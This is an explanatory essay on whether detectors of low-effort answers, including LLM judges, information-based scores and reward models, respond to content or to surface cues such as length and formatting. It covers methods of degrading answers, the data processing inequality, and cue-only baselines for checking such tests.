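# Do detectors of low-effort answers read content or surface cues?

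## Low-effort detectors and the degraded answers they are tested on

A low-effort detector scores written answers to identify those whose writer, human or model, did less work than the task called for. Conferences want such detectors for peer reviews, shopping sites want them for customer reviews, and people who oversee AI systems want them for the systems' output. A typical test of a detector starts with a good answer and damages it. In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024) took human-written reviews from the 2023 round of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its peer reviews. They kept the section headings and deleted every second sentence under each one. In their toy example, ten sentences become six because a section with only one sentence loses nothing.

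The shortened review gives the paper's authors less information. If the second sentence under "Strengths And Weaknesses" contained the criticism that the experiments lack an obvious comparison, that criticism is gone. But the review is also shorter and reads badly, because a sentence that begins with "This" may now follow an unrelated one. A detector that scores the full review higher could be responding to the missing criticism or to the missing words, and the test result is the same in both cases.

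The shortened review is a degraded answer, one that researchers made worse on purpose to stand in for a low-effort one. Length, fluency, format, style and a cut-off ending are surface cues, which a reader can pick up without understanding the content. Informativeness is how much information an answer gives about its subject beyond what a short synopsis already gives. Deleting sentences changes both the surface cues and the informativeness, which makes the test easier to build but its results harder to interpret.

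### Why researchers damage good answers

A conference has thousands of reviews on file but no record of which reviewers read the paper properly. Some collections do have quality labels, but they are small, and the labels measure the quality of the text rather than the effort that went into it. Xu and colleagues also used one such collection, about 180 reviews of student project proposals, in which an instructor had graded each review A, B or C.

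Each good answer can be degraded, so degraded answers are as easy to supply as good ones. If sentences are deleted from a review, nobody has to judge which version is worse, because everything in the shortened review was already in the original. Blackwell's order formalizes this idea in decision theory. A source of answers H is at least as informative as a source L if someone could produce L's answers from H's, using randomness if necessary, without seeing the task. Sentence deletion meets this condition, so we know before running any detector that the original is at least as informative as the shortened version.

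In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) treat the original human reviews as honest and high-effort, and the degraded ones as what a low-effort reviewer might submit. They call the test a "sanity check", which is probably the right name. A detector that cannot tell a review from half of the same review is unlikely to be useful, but passing the test is weak evidence that it can do anything more.

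Testing a detector on degraded reviews also assumes that the original reviews were careful and that the degraded ones resemble what low-effort reviewers write. Some of the original reviewers surely skimped too, so the reviews treated as good include some bad ones. The second assumption is also doubtful. In the model of effort that Lu and colleagues use for their theory, a low-effort reviewer sees only part of what a careful one sees, such as the quality of the writing but not whether the method is sound or the experiments valid. Deleting alternate sentences removes criticisms that took effort to find and remarks about typos at the same rate. The degraded review therefore meets the formal requirement of being a function of the careful review, but it doesn't look much like the work of the low-effort reviewer in the model.

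The mismatch matters more now that chatbots are common. Lu and colleagues point out that nobody can now filter out poor reviews by length, bad grammar or irrelevance to the paper, because a reviewer who does no work can have a language model write a long, fluent and relevant review. A detector that relies on length will do well on halved reviews but miss these generated ones.

### Three kinds of detector

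The most direct approach is to collect good and bad answers and train a classifier to separate them. *ReviewGuard* (2025) does this to detect deficient peer reviews at machine-learning conferences. It fine-tunes several language models and adds synthetic reviews to the training data, which an LLM wrote from paper abstracts without the full text. *ReviewGuard* reports that deficient reviews have a simpler structure, lower ratings and a more negative tone than sufficient ones. A classifier can detect all three differences without checking any of the review's claims against the paper. Because training favours any feature that separates the two classes, the classifier will rely on simple structure if that is enough to tell them apart.

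An LLM judge is a language model asked to rate an answer or choose the better of two, and it needs no training data. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the full text of the paper along with the review. They asked it to analyze the review's understanding of the paper, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness, then score it from 0 to 10. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge pairs of answers, with a prompt telling it not to let length influence its decision. This instruction is easy to add, but only an experiment can show whether the model follows it.

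An information-based score measures how much one answer reveals about another answer to the same task, without judging the quality of either. The idea comes from peer prediction, the study of how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can check. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proposed paying each person according to the mutual information between her answer and a peer's, that is, how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. The intuition is that two people who both looked hard at the same thing will have noticed some of the same details. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, adds that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong, while their answers are of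 little help in predicting hers.

The pointwise mutual information of an answer x and a reference answer y is

PMI(x; y) = log Pr(y given x) − log Pr(y).

The pointwise mutual information between x and y is positive when seeing x makes y less surprising. Averaged over many pairs, it equals the mutual information. The reference can be any other attempt at the same task, even a flawed one, as long as it contains some real information about the task.

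For free text the difficulty is to get hold of these probabilities. Nobody has seen enough reviews of one paper to count how often a given review occurs. Even for simple reports the limits are tight: *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) contains a proof that, with three or fewer pairs of reports, the only such measure with an unbiased estimator is the trivial one that always equals zero. Lu and colleagues get round this by letting a language model supply the distribution. A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Xu and colleagues put x into the prompt, tell the model that it is the second reviewer of the paper, force it to output y, and add up the log probabilities of y's tokens:

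log Pr(y given x) = sum over k of log Pr(token k of y, given x and the earlier tokens of y).

They estimate log Pr(y) by running the same prompt with "Not Available" in place of x, then subtract it from the conditional term. Their validation experiments used Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also from 2024. In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues use only the conditional term. Omitting log Pr(y) makes no difference when several answers are scored against the same reference, because log Pr(y) does not depend on x.

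As an example with invented numbers, suppose the reference review includes the words "too few datasets". Without the first review, x, in the prompt, the model gives these three words probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.02. With an x that contains a complaint about thin experiments, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.40. They have grown by factors of 2, 5 and 20, whose natural logarithms are 0.7, 1.6 and 3.0, so the phrase adds 5.3 to the PMI. If the complaint is deleted from x, the probabilities fall back to about where they were, and the phrase adds almost nothing to the PMI.

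This method needs a model that exposes its token probabilities, and many commercial services do not offer them. Robertson and Koyejo's alternative works with any chatbot. They show a language model, which they call the critic, two answers and ask whether both could come from the same source. Some pairs are real (two answers to the same task) and some are shuffled (answers to different tasks). The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real pairs that the critic labels as real, and the true negative rate, TNR, is the share of shuffled pairs that it labels as shuffled. The score is

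TVD-MI = TPR + TNR − 1.

The letters stand for total variation distance mutual information. Total variation distance is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test can open between two distributions, here the distribution of real pairs and that of shuffled pairs. A critic is one such test, and the gap it opens is TPR minus the rate of false positives, which is the same as TPR + TNR − 1. Its score is therefore a lower bound on the true distance. A critic that answers "same source" to 80% of real pairs and 10% of shuffled pairs gets 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, and one that always answers "same source" gets zero. (An appendix to the same paper scales the quantity to half this value, so anyone comparing figures should check which convention is in use.)

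In practice, the critic labels the gain in information as significant, little or none, and its prompt lists similar topics among the things to consider. Peer reviews meet that criterion easily, since two reviews of the same paper share its topic even when little work went into them. In Robertson and Koyejo's ICLR experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the critic, reviews from a faithful prompt averaged 0.901 and those from a low-effort prompt averaged 0.894.

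### What the data processing inequality covers

Information-based scores are attractive because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If you alter an answer without going back to the task, for example by deleting, reordering, translating or randomly replacing sentences, its mutual information with someone else's answer stays the same or falls. This is because any information the altered version carries about the other answer must have come from the original.

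If the degradation method works on the answer alone, the theorem guarantees that it cannot raise the true score on average over answers. This is useful for testing a detector, and an LLM judge has no comparable guarantee. The theorem does not guarantee that the score will fall, or establish by how much. A particular review may well score higher after losing a misleading sentence.

The guarantee does not cover strategies that go back to the task, such as writing a new review from the paper's abstract. Robertson and Koyejo also concede that it can fail when authors add unhelpful content that overlaps with other answers, for instance by including every specific detail from the source that another answer might mention.

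The larger gap is between the true score and the estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for their estimator. It assumes that the language model's predicted distribution of reference answers is within ε of the true one in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With enough data, the more informative source then scores no more than ε below the less informative one. They rightly call this a strong assumption. Nobody knows ε for peer reviews, and if it exceeds the information that the degradation removed, the proposition does not rule out degraded reviews scoring higher than the originals.

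Shared style is the most obvious source of error in the estimate. Suppose that all reviews at a conference open politely, number their complaints and end with ratings. Under the true distribution, seeing this style in x reveals nothing about y, because every review has it and Pr(y) already reflects it. A language model's estimate of Pr(y) from a bare prompt does not account for the style. Once x is in the prompt, the model can copy the style, which raises its probability for y and therefore the estimated PMI, even though x has revealed nothing about the paper. If seeing the style raises the probability of each token by only 2%, the estimate for a 400-token reference rises by about 7.9, more than the 5.3 from the real criticism in the example above.

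Deleting half the sentences of x leaves the model less style to copy, and the estimate can fall for that reason alone. A drop in an information-based score after deletion is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as a drop in a judge's score, but the ambiguity is easier to overlook because the theorem seems to guarantee that the score is valid. Lu and colleagues warn that even weak reviews can correlate well with language style and superficial information. To address this, they have a language model rewrite all answers into one plain format before scoring and, in a variant of the score, also put the paper's abstract into the prompt. Xu and colleagues adopt the same approach.

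### Shortcuts, and the numbers that measure detection

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. A common example, which Lu and colleagues repeat, is an image classifier that recognises cows only when they stand on grass. For a low-effort detector, a shortcut is a surface cue it relies on because the cue correlates with the label in the test data. Length can be a useful cue, since shorter answers usually contain less information, but it becomes a shortcut when every bad answer in the test is short and the bad answers outside the test are not.

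Researchers usually report a detector's performance as one of two numbers. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank bad answers above good ones. The standardised mean difference, d, is the difference between the average scores of good and bad answers, divided by the pooled standard deviation. Xu and colleagues subtract the average score of the original answers from that of the degraded ones, so d is negative in their tables when the originals score higher. Here the sign is reversed, so a positive d means that good answers score higher.

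If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, either number gives the other. Take a random good answer and a random bad one. The difference between their scores is again normal, its mean is the gap between the averages, and its standard deviation is √2 times the common one. The chance that the difference is positive is therefore

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Say a judge gives full reviews an average of 7 and degraded ones an average of 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then d is 0.5 and the AUC is Φ(0.35), or about 0.64. Suppose further that every review lost exactly one point when it lost its sentences. The judge would then prefer each original to its own degraded copy every single time, and the AUC would still be 0.64, because reviews differ so much among themselves. Someone who has to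 screen reviews without seeing the undamaged originals faces the 0.64.

The conversion also fails when the two numbers measure different things. For TVD-MI on ICLR reviews, Robertson and Koyejo report a d of 1.82, which the formula would convert to an AUC of 0.90, but they report an AUC of 0.544. Both reported figures can be correct. The d compares two broad categories of author after combining scores over many pairs of answers, which averages out much of the noise. The AUC uses the raw scores of single pairs and measures how often two faithful reviews together outscore a faithful one and a problematic one, where "problematic" covers deliberate distortion as well as low effort. The AUC of 0.544 is the relevant figure for judging one review at a time, and it is barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

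Neither number is enough to tell what the detector responded to. A detector that weighs the content would be expected to reach an AUC of 0.9 on reviews with every other sentence deleted, but so would one that counts words. Telling them apart requires running the detector on a second set of degraded answers, which lack the same information but match the originals in length, fluency, format and style. A drop in AUC from 0.9 to 0.85 would mean that the detector had been relying almost entirely on content, and a drop to 0.55 that it had been relying mostly on surface cues. Xu and colleagues took a step towards such a test when they had GPT-4o fill the gaps left by deletion with sentences meant to add nothing of substance.

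## How degraded answers are made and what marks each method leaves

A test builder can match degraded answers to good ones only on the surface cues she knows about, and the cues depend on how she degraded the answers. Deleting every other sentence makes a review short and choppy. A review that a model writes from the abstract alone may be longer and tidier than the human review it replaces. The table lists seven degradation methods. Its entries on length are expectations, which a builder should check on her own data.

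| Method | Information lost | Length compared with the good answer | Other surface marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at a fixed point | Everything after the cut | Shorter | Missing ending, lost later headings |
| Sentence deletion | Sentences from all parts of the answer | About half | Broken links between sentences, headings with little text under them |
| Deletion and refilling | The same sentences, unless the filler restores some of their content | About the same | Bland filler in the style of the refilling model |
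| Prompt for brevity or minimal effort | Whatever the model leaves out | Much shorter under a word limit, otherwise uncertain | Fragments, few details |
| Generic or template answer | Names, numbers and other specifics | Often about the same | Stock phrases, repeated layout, few digits and capital letters |
| Answer from the abstract only | Anything that only the full text contains | Often longer | Full set of headings, long lists, the generator's style |
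| Answer from a weaker model | Unknown, and different for each answer | Depends on the model | The weaker model's style and formatting |

### Truncation, deletion and refilling

Researchers truncate an answer by keeping only a fixed number of characters or a fixed fraction of it, counted from the start. What is lost depends on the order in which the answer presents its information. The ICLR 2023 review form had four sections: a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, its clarity and reproducibility, and a summary of the review. Cutting a review off halfway would usually remove the last headings, and probably more criticism than praise, since reviewers tend to list strengths first.

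If answers are cut at a fixed count, all the truncated ones have the same length, and a detector could find them by length alone. Answers already below the limit stay intact, so some "degraded" answers are identical to good ones. This may not be a large problem. When Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, cut 5,028 chatbot answers to their first 800 characters, only 24 were short enough to stay intact. Moving the cut back to the last full stop avoids an unfinished sentence but doesn't fix the length problem.

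Sentence deletion spreads the loss over the whole answer. The rule used by Xu and colleagues ends a sentence at every period, question mark, exclamation mark or line break, then keeps the odd-numbered sentences in each section, so every section keeps its opening sentence. Applied literally, the rule also splits sentences at "et al." and at the decimal point in "0.5". In numbered lists, which reviewers often write, it would count "1." as a sentence, so it could keep the numbers and delete the points. A builder who uses a rule like this should read a few dozen of the results before running any detector on them, because these fragments are very easy to detect and have nothing to do with effort.

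For the refilled version, Xu and colleagues put a placeholder where each deleted sentence had been and told GPT-4o to replace it with a sentence that adds no significant information, fits the surrounding style and does not contradict the rest. GPT-4o saw neither the paper nor the deleted sentences. The refilled review is about as long as the original, but up to half of its sentences are bland ones written by a language model. A detector of machine-written prose could flag these reviews without detecting that any criticism is missing.

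The way good answers are selected can also add a length cue. Xu and colleagues repeated their experiments on Yelp restaurant reviews, where quality varies much more than at ICLR, and kept only reviews of at least 1,000 characters. This is a sensible way to get decent reviews, but it makes length part of the definition of a good answer. A detector can then flag any halved review shorter than 1,000 characters by length alone, with no false alarms.

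Another method tried on the same data replaces a review with one of a different restaurant. This removes all the review's information about the right restaurant, yet the replacement is still ordinary human prose with a proper ending. It resembles a pasting error more than low effort, but it shows that an answer can lose a lot of information without changing in length or fluency. The remaining mark is the topic, since a review of a sushi bar may replace one of a pizzeria.

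### Prompts for low effort

Researchers can also ask a language model to do the task badly. Such an answer isn't guaranteed to contain less information than a good one, because the model works from the source text each time. Robertson and Koyejo list their prompts in unusual detail. They had GPT-4o-mini write answers under about 30 conditions for each task, which they sorted into four groups: faithful, style, strategic (deliberate distortion) and low effort. The faithful and style groups count as good faith.

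For summaries of news articles, the low-effort group has five conditions:

- a generic summary that would fit many articles;
- an "ultra concise" summary of exactly three bullet points with at most five words each;
- a standard template with minimal changes;
- a summary based only on the headline and first paragraph;
- a summary that avoids specific details.

The basic faithful prompt specifies three or four bullet points, each one concise sentence. Faithful summaries averaged 105.7 words, more than twice the 43.3-word average of the human-written references. Ultra-concise summaries averaged 15.2 words, slightly over their prompt's limit and about a seventh of the faithful length. A rule that flags every summary under 30 words would probably catch nearly all the ultra-concise summaries and almost none of the faithful ones.

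The other four conditions have no word limit, and Robertson and Koyejo describe the model as verbose in every condition except the ultra-concise one. A single score for "low effort" therefore averages one condition that a word count can detect with four that it may not, though Robertson and Koyejo report only weak correlations between their scores and length. The four also likely differ in how much information they lose. News stories put the main facts first, so a summary of the headline and first paragraph may lose little, while a summary that would fit many articles loses nearly everything.

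The inventory partly guards against detectors that judge effort by length alone. Its style group includes a "minimalist" condition, which calls for an extremely concise summary and counts as good faith, so both good-faith and degraded summaries can be short. This safeguard is weak if the minimalist summaries turned out as wordy as the rest.

All summaries also had a 150-token cap. English text averages about four tokens for every three words, so the average faithful summary, at 105.7 words, was roughly 140 tokens long. Some faithful summaries were presumably longer and hit the cap. If so, an ending cut off mid-sentence was a mark of the faithful summaries in this experiment, because the ultra-concise ones were too short to reach the cap.

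For peer reviews, the low-effort conditions are much the same, but the procedure differs. The conditions are very brief notes, generic notes that would suit any machine-learning paper, notes from the abstract, introduction and conclusion only, a filled-in template, and a checklist. GPT-4o-mini first took notes on the paper under the low-effort instruction, then turned them into a review with fixed headings and a professional tone. Because every condition used the same second step, differences in layout between careless and careful notes were unlikely to carry over into the reviews.

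ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with human-written text (1 is a perfect match), gives some idea of the effect. Faithful news summaries scored 0.259 and low-effort ones 0.123, while faithful reviews scored 0.267 and low-effort ones 0.265. The shared template may have hidden the marks of low effort in the reviews, which is what a test builder wants. But the second step may also have padded thin notes into ordinary reviews, which would have removed much of the difference in content too. Only the notes can show which happened, so anyone who repeats the experiment should keep them.

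### When the label describes a style

For German-to-English translation, one of the five low-effort prompts asks for a lazy and bad translation. The other four ask for one that is highly exaggerated, understated, dripping with sarcasm, or limited to simple words a child could understand. Robertson and Koyejo explain that this group covers inappropriate register and oversimplification as well as minimal effort. But a sarcastic translation takes at least as much work as a plain one, and it is hard to simplify a difficult sentence for a child without losing its meaning.

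The line between the good-faith and low-effort groups is also hard to defend. A translation with theatrical flair counts as good faith because the flair is treated as style, but an over-the-top translation counts as low effort. Humorous and poetic translations are in the good-faith group, while sarcastic ones are not. The good-faith group also includes a prompt to add numbers and statistics where possible, which encourages made-up figures. Only the lazy-translation prompt provides evidence about effort, so a detector that does well on this set may have learned which tones belong to which group.

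Peer review has a milder version of the problem. A review that concentrates on the writing rather than the content is in the style group, so it counts as good faith. In the theory of Lu and colleagues, however, a reviewer who can comment on the writing but not on the soundness of the method is the low-effort one, so the same review would be a good answer in one study and a bad answer in the other. Most authors who have received such a review would probably agree with Lu and colleagues, but a builder still has to decide how to classify it before she sees the scores.

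### Generic answers, abstracts and weaker models

A generic answer lacks names, numbers and other specifics. A program can count digits and capital letters without understanding the text, so they are surface cues, but they also partly reflect whether those specifics are present. Żatuchin similarly points out that the shares of capitals and digits, used as formatting statistics, partly track proper nouns. Surface cues and content therefore can't be cleanly separated for this method. The best a builder can do is add generic answers that contain irrelevant names and numbers, and check whether the detector still marks them down.

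The loss is easier to specify when a reviewer sees only the abstract, because it is whatever appears in the full paper but not in the abstract. Xu and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet only the abstract, which is safer than giving a model the whole text and telling it to skim, since the model may not follow that instruction. But they also asked for a thorough, detailed review with at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with sub-points and evidence from the paper. Without the paper, Claude could only elaborate on the abstract or make things up. The resulting review is likely to be long, orderly and confident, the opposite of a halved review on every surface cue.

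It also replaces a human review with a machine-written one. Xu and colleagues used a different model from the one that did the refilling, so that a fall in scores would not depend on one model's style. A closer comparison would have the same model write two reviews under the same instructions, one from the full paper and one from the abstract.

A more basic problem with using a weaker model for the bad answers is that they may be the best it can produce. It is also unclear which models are weaker at the task. Xu and colleagues had 20 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, review the same papers with the same prompt, and scored the reviews by their estimated mutual information with human ones. GPT-4o averaged 20.08 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 16.31, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than both, averaged 19.28. By this measure, someone who used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the bad reviews and GPT-4o-mini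 for the good ones would have the labels reversed.

The generator's style is also a very strong cue. Żatuchin's classifier was 97.84% accurate at identifying which of five current systems, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, had written an answer. It used only the first 800 characters of each answer, and the prompts were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common system would have given 31.5%. A second classifier reached 95.79% using only 24 formatting statistics, such as the share of lines that start with a list marker and the rate of bold type. If all the good answers in a test come from one model and all the bad ones from another, a detector can get a near-perfect score by identifying the model.

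Some of that accuracy comes from how Żatuchin collected the answers. One group of prompts was run with web search switched on, and many of them asked for sources, which changes the formatting of the answers. When the classifier was trained without that group, it recognised none of the 120 Grok answers in it, although a change in Grok's version may also have contributed. A test builder therefore has to match the settings as well as the model on both sides.

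### Unfinished answers can be the longest

Truncating answers or deleting sentences produces bad answers that are short. A token limit, by contrast, cuts off only answers that would have exceeded it, so the unfinished answers are as long as the limit allows.

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found that answers cut off by a token limit were among the longest in their data. Their set contains 900 answers to factual questions, which people labelled according to whether they contain a false claim. Three small open models from 2024 wrote the answers under a limit of 96 or 128 tokens, and 258 (28.7%) hit the limit and stopped mid-text. A detector that had learned from reviews cut in half that short answers are bad would favour these cut-off answers over complete one-line answers.

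The unfinished answers were also spread unevenly across datasets. The limit cut off 192 of the 297 answers to TruthfulQA, which has questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, but only 27 of the 300 answers to TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. A missing ending was therefore a fairly good clue to which dataset a question came from, and the share of false answers also differs between datasets.

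In Żatuchin's audit of chatbot answers about brands, collected between December 2025 and February 2026, a missing ending was almost enough to identify the model that wrote the answer. In the largest subset, 83.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers stopped mid-sentence under a cap of 1,024 output tokens, compared with 2.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.5% for Perplexity. Of the 5,028 answers used for the main classification, 1,107 were incomplete, and 1,065 of those came from Gemini 3 Flash.

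The low figure for GPT-5.2 understates the effect of the token cap, because 136 of its answers under the same cap came back completely empty, with no error message. These came from 43 of the 250 prompts, all of which call for long answers. When GPT-5.2 did answer those prompts, its median length was 4,104 characters, compared with 2,654 on the others. The cap caused the empty answers, so they aren't evidence of low effort, even though they look like an extreme case of it. Dropping them also creates a problem, because it removes the most demanding prompts for GPT-5.2 only.

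In another subset, a storage fault had cut Gemini's answers off at a median of 104 characters, against 1,894 for GPT-5.2. A standard sentiment score put GPT-5.2's answers 0.511 higher than Gemini's, on a scale from −1 to 1. After Żatuchin cut each GPT-5.2 answer to the length of its Gemini counterpart, the gap fell to 0.043, so nearly all of the apparent difference in tone came from the missing text.

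### What to record

Recording each answer's length and whether it is complete makes it possible to separate the effects of the two later. Valjakka and colleagues published both for every answer. In their analysis, LLM judges agreed with the human labels much less often on unfinished answers than on complete ones, but most of this difference is associated with length, and the missing ending adds little. The three best judges disagreed with the human labels on only 4–5% of the shortest answers, those of up to 32 tokens. For answers of 96 tokens or more, they disagreed on 18–19% of the complete ones and 20–23% of the unfinished ones.

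Someone building a set of degraded answers should store at least the following for each one:

- the original answer and an identifier that links the two, so that a later user can compare pairs;
- the degradation method with its settings, including the position of the cut or the list of deleted sentences, and which sentences are refilled;
- the full prompt, the exact model version, the date, the temperature and the token cap (Żatuchin could not establish which version of Grok had written some of the answers, because nobody had logged it);
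- the reason generation stopped, as the provider reports it, and whether the answer is empty;
- the length in tokens, words and characters, and the number of sentences, headings and list items;
- any intermediate text, such as reading notes, and the answer both before and after rewriting into a common format.

The stop reason is worth storing when an answer is generated, because it is hard to reconstruct from the text. Żatuchin had to infer it, and counted an answer as complete if its last character, ignoring trailing spaces and emphasis marks, was an emoji or closed a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row. By that test, 9.2% of Gemini's answers about Christmas gifts were incomplete. A stricter version, which also treated a final colon or closing formatting mark as a sign that the answer was cut off, put the figure at 39.4%.

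## Measuring how well surface cues alone do

After recording the length, layout and ending of every answer, a builder can measure how well these properties alone separate good answers from degraded ones. She does this with a cue-only baseline, a detector that uses only surface cues. Building one takes an afternoon at most. She should do it before starting on the real detector, because a very high baseline score means the test needs repair.

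### From word counts to whole answers

The simplest baseline is the word count. Its AUC can be computed without training, as the share of pairings in which the good answer is longer than the degraded one. A value far below 0.5 is as much of a warning as one far above it, because the degraded answers then tend to be longer and a detector could identify them by their length. Accuracy, unlike AUC, requires a cut-off, which the builder should choose on one part of the data and test on the rest.

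The strength of the word-count baseline depends on how the test presents the answers. Suppose the natural logarithm of review length has a standard deviation of 0.6, so that about two thirds of reviews have between 55% and 182% of the typical number of words. Halving a review lowers the logarithm by 0.69, so d is 0.69/0.6, or 1.16, and the AUC of the word count is Φ(0.82), or 0.79. But if the test pairs each review with its own halved copy, choosing the longer text is correct every time, and a judge that picks the original in 95% of pairs does worse than that.

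The next step up is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. Useful features are the numbers of words, sentences, headings, list items and bold phrases, the average sentence length, the density of punctuation, and whether the last character closes a sentence. For data like *ReviewGuard*'s, where deficient reviews have lower ratings, the rating is useful too. An original and its degraded copy should always be on the same side of the split between training and test data, as should all reviews of one paper. Otherwise the classifier may score higher because it was trained on the same material. Length should be entered as a set of bands rather than a single number, because a logistic regression can only move the probability in one direction as a feature increases. In a set that mixes halved reviews with answers that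 hit a token limit, the bad answers can be both the shortest and the longest.

The strongest baseline is a model that gets the whole answer but not the task. For peer reviews, this is a classifier fine-tuned on the reviews without the papers. For translations, the model gets the translations without the source sentences, and for an information-based score, it gets one answer without the reference answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) used this kind of partial-input baseline for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Nobody can do this task properly from the hypothesis alone, so accuracy above chance comes from regularities in how people wrote the hypotheses, such as frequent use of "never" in contradictions.

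A partial-input baseline is harder to interpret for low effort, because it has access to more than surface cues. A review that would suit any paper contains little information, and a good language model can often recognise it without seeing the paper. If the partial-input baseline does as well as the full detector, the builder knows that her test doesn't require the paper, but not whether length or layout is enough to identify low-effort answers. She needs the two simpler baselines to find that out.

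### How to read the comparison

If word count alone reaches an AUC of 0.93 on a set of degraded reviews and an LLM judge reaches 0.91, the test can't support a claim that the judge evaluates content, because counting words works at least as well. An AUC of 0.96 wouldn't support the claim either, since the judge could be combining length with another surface cue, such as broken links between sentences. The 0.03 difference between 0.96 and 0.93 also can't be attributed to content, because a judge that ignored length completely could reach 0.96 too.

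For the same reason, a high baseline shows only that a detector could use the cue, not that the judge does. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) made this point about natural language inference in *Partial-input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, But They Don't*. A baseline of 0.93 is evidence of a fault in the test, but the detector may still be good.

A low baseline is more encouraging, but it shows only that the cues included in it predict poorly. A classifier with no feature for the share of capital letters will miss generic answers that lack proper nouns. The size of the test set also matters. On 150 test pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 percentage points either way, so a score of 70% doesn't show that a detector is better than the baseline. The builder should compute the difference between detector and baseline on the same answers and report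 its confidence interval.

### Two style probes and a set of reward models

None of the 2026 studies that work through these checks is about low effort itself, but their methods apply directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. It has 2,830 questions, each with two answers by Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini wrote the "chosen" answer using a list of the points that the particular user cared about, and wrote the "rejected" answer under instructions to avoid those points. A rejected answer is therefore a degraded answer that is fluent and on topic but leaves out what the user wanted to know.

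To test whether style could identify the rejected answers, Ma and colleagues trained two logistic regressions on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used only the relative frequencies of 150 function words, which carry little content. It was right 61.4% to 65.0% of the time, depending on the topic, compared with 50% for guessing. The other used token count, sentence count, average sentence length, punctuation density and the share of distinct words, and it was right 62.4% to 64.9% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style can't reliably separate the two kinds of answer.

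Most of the reward models can't reliably separate them either. In the same appendix, six reward models have accuracies between 59.5% and 68.0%, with an average of 63.7%. The two crude style probes do about as well, with an average of 63.6%. (In the main results, the six reward models have a wider range, from 54.4% to 70.9%.) Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, does clearly better at 72% to 76%.

The probes may have done better than the reward models. Ma and colleagues don't say whether the probes classified single answers or chose between the two answers to a question, as the reward models did. Choosing between two is easier. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe that classifies single answers with 65% accuracy has a d of 0.77 and would pick the right answer from a pair about 71% of the time, which is above all six figures in the appendix. But the probes were trained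 on this data and the reward models were not, so the reward models had no particular reason to have learned these cues. The numbers are compatible with reward models that ignore style and are simply not very good at the task.

The paraphrase check was meant to settle whether reward models read content or surface cues. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, paraphrased every answer. Word overlap between chosen and rejected answers (ROUGE-1) fell from 0.404 to 0.344, so the paraphrasing altered the wording. No reward model's accuracy changed by more than 2.1 percentage points.

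The reward models' stable accuracy on paraphrased answers is decent evidence that they weren't reacting to particular phrases. It is weaker evidence about length and layout, which a paraphrase can leave mostly unchanged. The style probes' accuracy on the paraphrased answers is missing. If it fell to 50%, the reward models' stable accuracy would be strong evidence that they use content, but if it stayed at 65%, the cues survived the paraphrasing and the evidence is weak. Rerunning the cue-only baseline takes minutes, so it is worth doing after any paraphrase check.

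### Searching for cues that nobody listed

Both style probes depend on a list of features that someone drew up by hand. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the list. It gives GPT-4o small batches of unlabeled examples and asks for surface patterns, such as "The response has more than 300 words", each written as a line of Python that returns true or false. A program then runs every pattern on the data and keeps those that are associated with one label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part. The association is measured by the odds ratio, the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A correction for multiple testing is essential, since some of several hundred patterns will fit any labels by chance.

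Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search on RewardBench 2, a 2025 collection of preferred and rejected answers in six subsets. In the Focus subset, responses of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected, with an odds ratio of 6.39, as were responses with more than three bullet points, with an odds ratio of 6.11. Of the long responses, 82% were rejected, which together with the odds ratio implies about 42% for the rest. Longer responses also tended to be rejected in the Ties subset, which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as built to be neutral in length. In the subset on precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that the subset has no such surface cues or that the search tried the wrong patterns.

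Bad answers are long in Focus but short in a set of halved reviews. A detector that had learned "short is bad" from the reviews would do worse than chance on Focus, while one that had learned to value content might do well on both. Running a detector on two datasets with opposite cues is therefore an easy extra check.

Some of the patterns aren't really shortcuts. In the safety subset, words of apology are associated with the preferred answer at an odds ratio of 25.5. But a polite refusal is often the right response to a harmful request, so the apology is partly what makes the answer good. An odds ratio can't distinguish these patterns from shortcuts, so a person has to review the list and decide which are which.

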